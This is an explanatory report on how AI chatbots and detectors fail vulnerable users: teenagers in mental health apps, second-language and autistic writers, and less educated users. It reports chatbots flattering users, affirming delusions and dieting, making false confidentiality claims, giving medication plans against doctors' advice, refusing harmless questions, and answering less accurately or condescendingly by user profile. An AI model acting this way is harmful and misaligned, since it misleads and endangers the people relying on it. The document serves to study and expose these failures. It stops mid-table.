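A trial result also applies only to the version that researchers tested. Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot for people worried about their eating, as a scripted program, and a trial found that it reduced women's concerns about weight. The company running it later added generative AI. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association stopped offering Tessa after users reported that it was giving them dieting advice. The association was closing its human-staffed helpline at the time, so people lost both services.

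### Why results in adults may not apply to teenagers

Therabot and ChatMind were tested on adults. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that teenagers are more sensitive to social approval and rewards, so a chatbot that flatters its users may have a stronger hold on them. Teenagers also tend to disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually, which makes the danger harder to detect.

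Many serious conditions, including bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and eating disorders, usually begin between about 12 and 30, so some teenagers who download an app for stress will be in the early stages of an undiagnosed illness. Encouragement and a breathing exercise may be fine for an adult after a bad week, but they could delay treatment for a teenager who is becoming psychotic, and longer delays tend to lead to worse outcomes.

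Few studies have looked at teenagers separately. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined results from adolescents and young adults and found an effect of 0.43 on depression. Effects were statistically significant for scripted chatbots and those that pick from stored replies, but not for chatbots that generate their own replies. The estimate for that last group was very uncertain, so a large benefit can't be ruled out.

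The largest chatbot study of young people tested Alongside, which schools provide. According to Common Sense Media, students' distress was lower after one month. By three months the overall improvement had disappeared, though students who started with high distress were still better off. The study found little effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness.

### Five apps and 3,100 exchanges

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media tested five apps with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which works on mental health technology. The testers posed as young people aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps. They started with everyday problems, such as school stress, and moved on to more serious ones, covering 13 conditions and concerns in all. Psychiatrists from the lab reviewed the transcripts.

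| Service | Who writes to the teenager | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | A trained human coach, with suggestions from AI | Minimal |
| Alongside | A chatbot that alerts school staff | Low |
| Wysa consumer app | A chatbot without human oversight | Unacceptable |

The other two apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April, during the testing period. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. Common Sense Media found no notice to users, explanation or referral to other care. Youper disappeared shortly after the testers sent the companies their preliminary findings, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. Anyone who relied on either app lost it without warning, and a trial of symptoms would not measure that loss.

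The testers called the consumer apps' most consistent failure "missed breadcrumbs". For example, a teenager mentions rapid weight loss, later complains of stomach pain after meals, and then talks about reaching a particular weight. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest an eating disorder. A clinician would connect them, but the apps tended to respond to each message separately, with sympathy or a question about feelings.

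In one of these conversations, Wysa congratulated the tester on losing weight and asked how to keep up the "positive momentum". It started its crisis procedure only after the tester used one explicit term, which suggests that it was reacting to particular words rather than to the pattern in what the tester said. When another tester described being able to see the future, a possible sign of psychosis, Wysa called this "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity".

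Some of Wysa's failures came from its design. After a tester expressed suicidal intent, the app offered several options, including "You misunderstood". If the tester chose that one, the app changed the subject without asking more. It also lost a safety plan (a list of coping steps and contacts for use in a crisis) that a tester had made earlier the same day.

Even a kind, accurate reply can be the wrong treatment. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often seek reassurance, and the relief it brings makes them more likely to seek it again. Therapists treat this by helping patients tolerate the doubt without reassurance. A chatbot that offers comfort at any hour strengthens the habit instead, and users who feel better after every conversation have no reason to suspect it.

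The school services did much better in simulated crises. A real person followed up with the guardian and the school, within 15 minutes in Sonar's case. But Sonar's rating is weak evidence about chatbots, because a human coach writes every message, though coaches might start approving the AI's suggestions without much thought. The school service Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a school counsellor relying on its alerts could have missed a student in danger.

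### How far to trust the assessment, and Wysa's reply

The testers were adults imitating teenagers, and real teenagers may write differently. They used three accounts for Alongside and one for each of the other apps. The published findings describe patterns and striking examples without giving an error rate for each app, so we can't tell how often Wysa would miss a real crisis. The assessment also didn't measure whether anyone's health got better or worse.

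These limits matter less for the most serious failures. Wysa, which is open to 13-year-olds, played a sexual game with a tester posing as one, and an app should not do that even rarely. The school services, which have human staff, were safer than Wysa in these simulations, but the assessment can't show how much of that came from the staff and how much from other differences in design.

Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, replied that the free app is "a bounded, evidence-based self-help tool for adults", not a crisis service or a replacement for therapy. According to Malinsky in *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*, Aggarwal also said that the review did not cover Wysa's separate product for children. The company said it had dealt with some of the problems, including the lost safety plans.

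The children's product might have done better, but the consumer app's terms of service allow anyone aged 13 or over to use it, Apple's store rated it suitable for age 9 and up, and Wysa didn't ask users their age. If the app is only for adults, the company could say so in its terms and check users' ages.

Wysa has more research behind it than most apps, with dozens of peer-reviewed publications. The FDA has also given it a "Breakthrough Device" designation for adults with chronic pain and depression. That designation is meant to speed up the development and review of a promising device. It is not an approval, and it applies only to adults, but a worried parent could easily take it to mean that the app is safe for a teenager.

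### How 29 chatbots responded to suicidal messages

Researchers at Wrocław Medical University in Poland sent increasingly serious messages to 24 mental health chatbots and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They based the messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess risk. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), none of the 29 responded adequately. The researchers rated 14 inadequate and 15 marginal, meaning the response was lacking but unlikely to increase the risk. One chatbot answered a statement of suicidal intent with "It's great to see that you're determined!"

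The most common error was giving phone numbers for the wrong country, which 18 of the 23 chatbots that recommended emergency care did at first. Even after the researchers told the chatbots where they were, only slightly more than half supplied the right number, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. A person in crisis can't tell that a number is wrong until they call it, and may not try a second one. This error should be one of the easiest to fix, because a developer can store a checked list of numbers and ask users where they live.

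A chatbot that strongly urged someone to get help could still fail for giving an American phone number in Poland, so "none adequate" sounds worse than the details suggest. The study appeared in August 2025, and developers may have fixed some of these faults since. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention, who was not involved, told Scienceline that the study's messages might not represent what real people write.

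Chatbots recognise suicidal intent most easily when users state it plainly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed reasonably well with experts when the risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that only hinted at suicidal intent.

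Chatbots can also be too cautious. Some have refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?", which could make someone less willing to ask for help. Giving someone the correct number for a crisis line may not be enough. In one set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, nobody reported calling a crisis line that a chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral distressing. Nobody has yet followed young users over time to see whether chatbots raise or lower their risk of suicide.

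### Stigma and agreement with delusions

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) compares chatbots' behaviour with what professional guidance expects of a therapist. In one of its two kinds of experiment, researchers led by Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, described people with different conditions and asked the models about them. Some models stigmatised people with alcohol dependence more than people with depression. This could harm someone with a drinking problem who tries a chatbot first and concludes that a therapist would judge them too.

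In the other, the researchers gave models an excerpt from a real therapy session, followed by a statement that showed a symptom. Some models failed to challenge delusions such as "I know I'm actually dead", and some encouraged them. The researchers think this probably came from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Most users find agreement pleasant, but someone with a delusion needs a reply that gently questions it.

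More advanced models did not solve the problem at the time. "Bigger models and newer models show as much stigma as older models," Moore told Stanford (2025). Better instructions may not be enough either. NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which trained peer counsellors talked to versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to act as CBT therapists. Psychologists who reviewed the transcripts still found 15 types of ethical risk, including badly handled crises.

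Chatbots also seem to treat warmth as good care. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots rating possible replies to suicidal patients gave high marks to warm, validating ones that experts considered inappropriate. Users may well make the same mistake, which would make bad advice especially hard to detect when its tone is kind.

### "Therapists" on Character.AI

Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, but such characters are easy to find. In January 2026, two US consumer groups published *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a test of five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. The test involved an open-ended conversation with each character about mental health problems and doubts about an antidepressant.

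At first, the characters discouraged the test user from stopping the medication abruptly. Later in the conversations, two of them supported tapering it off under the chatbot's supervision and wrote a personal plan for doing so. One told the user to follow its plan over the doctor's advice. Other replies, such as "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could," flattered the user's judgement.

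All five characters also said that the conversations were confidential. This was false, because Character.AI's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. The claim could lead someone to reveal things they would otherwise keep private. A company could prevent this without a clinical trial by checking what its characters tell users against its privacy policy.

Five conversations can't show how often Character.AI's therapist characters give dangerous advice, and the groups were campaigning for tighter rules. But they tested popular characters and got these replies without elaborate tricks. The results also fit the wider evidence. Zuromski and colleagues found that companion chatbots generally handle simulated teenage crises worse than general-purpose chatbots and refer users to help less often, probably because their makers design them to build an emotional connection and keep people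 talking.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, which says that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

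A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is the user's words and the model's own earlier replies, which can make the model more likely to agree with the user. Safety training that relies mainly on short examples may not prepare the model for this. The people most likely to have such long conversations include lonely or distressed users with nobody else to talk to, so a test that sends one message and scores one reply will miss the problem in the conversations where it matters most. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that simulates whole conversations.

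OpenAI has reported large improvements since then. According to The Decoder, the company said an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. But OpenAI has also estimated that more than a million people a week show suicidal intent when talking to ChatGPT. If 5% of a million conversations went wrong, there would be 50,000 failures a week. The true number is probably lower, because the test used especially difficult conversations.

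In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes intended to help ChatGPT detect danger that emerges gradually, which is the breadcrumbs problem. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Without the starting rate, users can't tell how often the model still fails. A 39% increase would bring safe responses to about 70% if they started at 50%, or to about 97% if they started at 70%.

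In outside tests reported in November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had also become better at handling direct talk of suicide, but they still failed to recognise many other mental health conditions in teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2025).

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it reran the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made, and the organisation rated it an Unacceptable risk.

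Testers received the alerts meant for parents only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. When they wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert arrived.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. This may be partly right, because if the alerts depend on a pattern building up over weeks, new test accounts will make them look worse than they are for a long-standing user. But a parent who has just linked an account will probably expect an alert the first time their child mentions suicide, and is unlikely to know that one may not come.

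## How reliable is AI for neurodivergent people and second-language students?

The best commercial detectors of AI-written text now rarely flag ordinary human writing, but some free ones flag almost all of it, and students can't choose which one their school uses. Several chatbots have also given more timid advice to users who say they are autistic, and less accurate answers to users who seem to have little schooling or weak English.

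### What an AI-text detector measures

Many detectors estimate how predictable a text is. A language model calculates how likely each word was, given the words before it. Researchers summarise the result as perplexity, and lower perplexity means more predictable writing. If the model gave each word a probability of about 1 in 20, the perplexity is about 20. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much the sentences vary in length and structure. AI-written text tends to score low on both.

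Like AI text, a lot of careful human writing is predictable. Students working in a second language may stick to common words and sentence patterns they know are correct, which makes the next word easier to predict. Pangram, which sells a detector, agrees that tools based on perplexity and burstiness often mistake second-language writing for AI. Detectors can also misclassify formulaic genres. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which literature reviews were especially likely to be wrongly flagged as AI, presumably because of their formal style.

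Other detectors, called classifiers, learn from large collections of human and AI writing. They may find better clues than perplexity, but it is hard to tell what those clues are. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the copied passage, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. The teacher and student therefore have nothing to check the verdict against.

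### From the 2023 study to current detectors

In 2023, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) through seven AI detectors. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the human-written TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's later account, reports that simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays with ChatGPT increased the false positives. Using ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's reduced them, so a student could lower the chance of being flagged by using AI.

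The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor who found that Turnitin's detector flagged international students far more often than other students. One flagged student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings. In another case, the instructor had worked on the outline and drafts of the flagged paper.

The 61% figure, which people still quote, describes detectors from early 2023, and the best ones have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's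 true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, so we can learn little from this test about how detectors would judge a language learner's school essay.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. A BFI research brief of the same title (2025) reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to Chicago Booth, all three commercial detectors tested lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, so they are poorly suited to checking short exam answers.

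The best recent evidence on second-language writers comes from *Style as a Confound*, in which Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free AI detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for one that relies on simple word statistics. A widely used classifier, RoBERTa, flagged 93%. A rate of 0% doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a detector that never flagged anything would also have a rate of 0%.

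Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version a human editor had polished. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, even though the author and content stayed the same. A student who doesn't know which detector the school uses therefore can't rely on advice to "write more naturally".

Predictable wording doesn't explain every detector's mistakes. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, on texts that included the English essays from the 2023 study, and found almost no correlation between its scores and how predictable the wording was.

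### What the companies reply, and where their figures stop

Turnitin says it trained its detector on writing by second-language learners and found no statistically significant bias against them in texts long enough for its tool. It admits that its false positive rate is "slightly higher-than-comfortable" on submissions under 300 words. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, a Turnitin executive says the company tests to keep false positives under 1% and doesn't report scores below 20%. The company accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result.

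Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for its own detector on academic essays, and quotes a figure of 0.51% from Turnitin. Each company measured its rate on its own data, and the FTC's order against Workado shows why it matters what kind of text such a figure covers.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels a school treats as an accusation. GPTZero and Pangram can label an essay "AI", "mixed" or human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. False positives were very rare when only the "AI" label counted, but much more common when "mixed" counted too. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. A company can truthfully advertise the rate for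 the "AI" label alone, but that rate understates the false positives at a school that also acts on "mixed" labels.

Many second-language students also use AI to translate a phrase or correct their grammar, often with permission. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of research abstracts with only light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. AI did change these texts, so the flags are not exactly errors, but a student who followed the rules could still be accused of cheating. Meanwhile, more than 96% of AI-written versions got past both detectors after "humanizing", which disguises AI text.

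### Autistic and dyslexic writers

Neurodivergent people, including autistic and dyslexic people, have reported similar accusations. Chambers and Kelley mention an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation. The International Center for Academic Integrity says on its website that detectors often misjudge neurodivergent students and those who use assistive writing software. This is plausible, especially for dyslexic students whose software rewrites sentences, but the page gives no error rate.

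Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI-text detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The autism posts were shorter, which can make a false positive more likely. But when the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the gap grew slightly, with 1.7% of autism forum posts flagged and 1.2% of general ones.

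This is weak evidence of a small bias. The autism forums and the general forums each included both autistic and non-autistic people, and recent posts could contain AI-written text. Schools are also unlikely to use a detector built for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The usual explanation for the bias didn't fit well, because perplexity and burstiness were slightly higher in the autism posts, which should have made them look more human.

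### Why a 1% error rate can still mean many false accusations

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through an AI detector. AI wrote 1,000 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those. The table compares the results with false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

| | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 90 | 450 |
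| All flags | 990 | 1,350 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 33% |

In this example, a student flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate is 91% likely to be guilty, though a teacher who hears that rate may assume 99%. For a group with the higher error rate, the figure is 67%. That likelihood also depends on how common cheating is. If AI had written only 100 of the 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of them along with 99 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

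Most universities have both native speakers and second-language students. If second-language students wrote 900 of the 9,000 honest essays, or a tenth, and were falsely flagged at the 5% rate, they would receive 45 of the 126 false flags, more than a third.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. A student who submits 20 honest essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and about a 64% chance at the 5% rate, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do it again. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some would get several, and a teacher might wrongly treat the second as confirmation of the first.

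Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation before switching off Turnitin's detector. Do recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that the university had checked about 75,000 papers in a year, so a 1% false positive rate implied around 750 wrongly flagged papers. That is a slight overestimate, since some of the papers presumably did contain AI text. Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that a detector score can justify a closer look but never a verdict, and that universities should consider drafts, version history and whether students can discuss their argument.

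This is good advice, and Turnitin's executive also says a score should lead to a conversation. But an autistic student may explain their work badly if that conversation is unexpected, and someone who writes by dictation may have few drafts to show.

### Education plans and simplified teaching

Teachers of disabled children have a strong practical reason to use AI, because time they now spend on paperwork could go to teaching. In the United States, schools write an individualized education program (IEP) for each eligible disabled pupil that sets out the pupil's goals and support. Special educators spend 6 to 10 hours drafting each one and another 3 to 4 hours on annual reviews, according to *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026).

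The paper cites a randomised trial by Rakap and Balikci in which AI helped teachers write better goals for autistic preschoolers, and write them more efficiently. The trial scored goals on whether they were SMART, which usually stands for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. This is evidence that AI can help with the document, but neither result shows that the children made more progress. A goal such as "Maya will name 20 pictured objects by June" can look excellent even if Maya can already name 50.

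The paper's own system turns interviews between parents and teachers in Taiwan into draft goals. The software forces the output into a fixed structure, which prevents missing sections, but the model can still fill a section with invented details. The paper lists hallucination among the main risks. A teacher who knows the child may catch the mistake, but one with 30 plans to finish may miss it, and a young child can't be expected to notice it.

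A less obvious risk of AI feedback and tutoring is that the personalised learning companies promote can mean lower expectations for some students. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that models changed their feedback on writing when the researchers described the student differently. Feedback for English learners concentrated on grammar and mechanics, while feedback for students with a learning disability concentrated on fixing words and sentences and used simpler vocabulary. A dyslexic student may well want help with spelling, but also needs feedback on the argument, such as being told that two paragraphs contradict each other.

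In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), most models gave simpler explanations of maths and science problems when a student's profile mentioned a disability, though GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did the opposite. Simpler explanations aren't always worse, and many students would welcome them. But a word like "disabled" doesn't show whether a student understands algebra, and a student who sees only the easier explanation won't know there was a fuller one.

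Software that simplifies text for people with dyslexia or intellectual disabilities can change its meaning, and common readability formulas can't detect this because they measure the lengths of words and sentences. If a college writes, "You can leave the course without paying if you tell us by Friday," a tool could shorten this to, "You can leave the course without paying." The shorter sentence gets a better readability score, but a student who relies on it may miss the deadline and be charged. A company that advertises easier reading should also test whether readers understand the text correctly.

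### Software that claims to read emotions

Some emotion-recognition products are meant to tell an autistic person what someone else is feeling. Others monitor pupils' faces and report to the teacher. Both usually match facial movements to labels such as "happy" or "angry", and psychologists disagree about whether emotions can be identified this way.

Psychologists in the tradition of Paul Ekman hold that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions that people recognise across cultures. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that expressions and emotions are much too loosely linked for a face alone to reveal an emotion. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and they may scowl because they are concentrating. On this view, a system can detect scowls very accurately and still be wrong about anger. A company that measured accuracy on actors' posed expressions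 would have tested the easier task of recognising expressions.

The problem is probably worse for people whose expressions differ from those in the training data. Dodd describes research in which emotion detectors mistook the facial grammar of sign language for anger. The AI incidents Dodd summarises include emotion recognition aimed at autistic students in classrooms. An autistic pupil who looks blank while listening closely could be reported for not paying attention, and might never learn that software was the reason.

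An autistic adult who uses an emotion-recognition tool privately can at least compare its output with what people say and stop using it. But someone who bought it because they find faces hard to read is poorly placed to notice its errors. The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't cover an app used at home.

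Marketing to parents can also mislead without citing an accuracy figure. Dodd cites a study of 38 autism technology start-ups, most of which described autism in medical terms as a crisis needing urgent technological help. Some played on parents' guilt about "missed developmental windows". Frightened parents are less likely to wait for evidence that a product works.

### Advice for people who say they are autistic

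Many autistic people ask chatbots for advice about work and relationships. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how the advice changes when users mention autism. They turned 12 common stereotypes into everyday choices, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks, and collected 345,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

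Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% of the time when they didn't. Across the six models tested, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also became more likely to recommend avoiding confrontations, new experiences and dates. But mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in only half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and it had little effect in situations about honesty or low intelligence.

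These choices have no correct answer, so the results don't measure accuracy. In the researchers' original example about drinks, the user is drained after a long day, so staying at home may be sensible. The 11 autistic adults they interviewed disagreed about the advice. Some found it affirming, while others called it infantilising or worried that it would leave people isolated. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics", and another said it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

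Autistic users still have good reasons to value chatbots. Wohn and colleagues cite research in which many described AI as supportive and free of judgement. In one study, participants preferred a chatbot to a person for advice on workplace communication, partly because it was convenient and gave structured answers. Specialists who reviewed the advice thought some of it could be misleading or harmful. Both groups can be right, because people can easily judge whether a conversation was comfortable but may not know for months whether the advice was good.

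Users may get better advice by describing a specific need than by giving a diagnosis. For example, a user who writes "Noisy bars exhaust me, but I want to know my coworkers better" gives the model a reason to suggest lunch instead. The models usually changed their advice when users stated a particular trait, so they would probably take a stated need into account too, though the researchers didn't test this approach.

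A chatbot can also be wrong about its user. Dodd describes a study of 348 conversations from a careers platform with more than 46,000 neurodivergent users. The chatbot invented a university degree for one person and claimed skills they didn't have. Some users took the polished false version as a sign that they were inadequate, even though such errors should be easy to spot, since people know what they studied.

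### Less accurate answers for some users

A model's accuracy can also depend on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of the user. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. In one experiment, the biographies differed almost only in education and country. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

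| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| US, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| US, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 26 percentage points lower for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama did badly with every biography, including the educated American's, so irrelevant personal details may have distracted it regardless of their content. On TruthfulQA, Claude fell from 78.2% to 66.2% for the less educated Iranian user, but Llama did slightly better with these biographies than without one.

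Other biographies in the study also varied the user's English proficiency. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers, with the largest drops for those who also had little education.

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It wouldn't tell a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested a topic closer to the user's interests. MIT News' *Study* reports that 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Users can at least see a refusal, but a user who gets a wrong answer has no way to know that the same model would have answered a professor correctly.

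The biographies were caricatures. One described "Alexei", who comes from a small village, fishes, repairs old cars and writes in broken English. Few people introduce themselves like that before asking a science question, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use. But chatbots with a memory feature can collect similar details over many conversations, and users may forget they are stored.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) did a partial retest on later models in *Who's Asking?* and found smaller gaps. They described users with different reading levels but didn't vary the quality of the users' English. On difficult science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5% for users with the lowest reading level and 53.8% for those with the highest. On general trivia, it scored about 92.5% for both.

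Some other user descriptions lowered scores more. On short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.5% with no description, 14.5% for users described as credulous and 16.0% for users described as sceptical, so its worse answers were not limited to people who seemed easy to fool.

In the same study, telling the models to act as objective question-answering assistants generally made their accuracy depend less on the user's description. The main tests included this instruction, so a chatbot without it might show larger gaps in accuracy.

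The way a question is written can affect a model's accuracy even if users say nothing about themselves. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models were less accurate on average when questions were in non-standard dialects of English. Among general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in the worst-affected dialects, including Singaporean and African American English. Part of that drop would occur with any rewording, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses.

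The most recent evidence, from September 2026, covers 34 freely available models. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help, had an AI translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency, and had another model grade the replies on a five-point scale. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency, such as its vocabulary or spelling, by one point out of four improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger.

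These effects are modest, though they could be larger for someone whose English is weak in several ways. One of the strongest influences was "content", meaning how fully the request developed its ideas, and a human would give a worse reply to a vague request too. The grading was also imperfect, as the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's.

The models rarely copied users' spelling or grammar mistakes, so the replies looked correct, but the models tended to copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary, which a language learner is less likely to notice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users can get better answers by writing more fluent requests, but this is little help to people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write in English.

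## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A model can tell to some extent when it is likely to be wrong. Its calculations usually contain some information about whether an answer is right, and developers can extract that information in several ways. But the confidence a model states in words is often too high, and the available signals tend to be weakest on hard or unfamiliar questions, where people who depend on the model need them most.

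### Where a confidence signal comes from

Suppose a blind user photographs a medicine box and the app answers "Metformin 500 mg". A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. If it gave "Metformin" 98%, "500" 55% and "mg" 99%, the average is 84%. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses this average to measure confidence because it needs only one answer and no extra questions.

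In this invented example, the average hides the model's uncertainty about the dose. Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that splits its probability between "500 mg" and "500 milligrams" appears uncertain even if it has read the label correctly.

A developer can avoid the wording problem by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers. Software then groups the answers by meaning, so that "500 mg" and "half a gram" count as the same answer. If eight of the ten agree, the confidence is 80%. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the necessary knowledge often gives contradictory answers. But ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and they can't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as reading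 a smudged 8 as a 3.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a number from 0 to 100. The model generates that number as text, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, call this the most practical method for real products but note that the scores are poorly calibrated without further training.

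A developer can also have a separate model check each answer against the question and the photo. In a cheaper version, called P(True), the developer shows the same model its answer in a fresh chat, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of "yes". A checker may make the same mistake as the first model or be too lenient. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that AI graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

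### What an app can use when it rents a model

Many apps rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, sending it the photo over the internet and receiving text. The app's developer can always ask for a stated confidence, repeat the question or pay for a second model to check the answer. Whether the developer can also get token probabilities depends on the vendor and the model. The developer can't use methods that read a model's internal activity, because those require a copy of the model.

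Even a crude check can help considerably. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four rented models 4,326 difficult factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results as shares of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
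|---|---|---|---|---|
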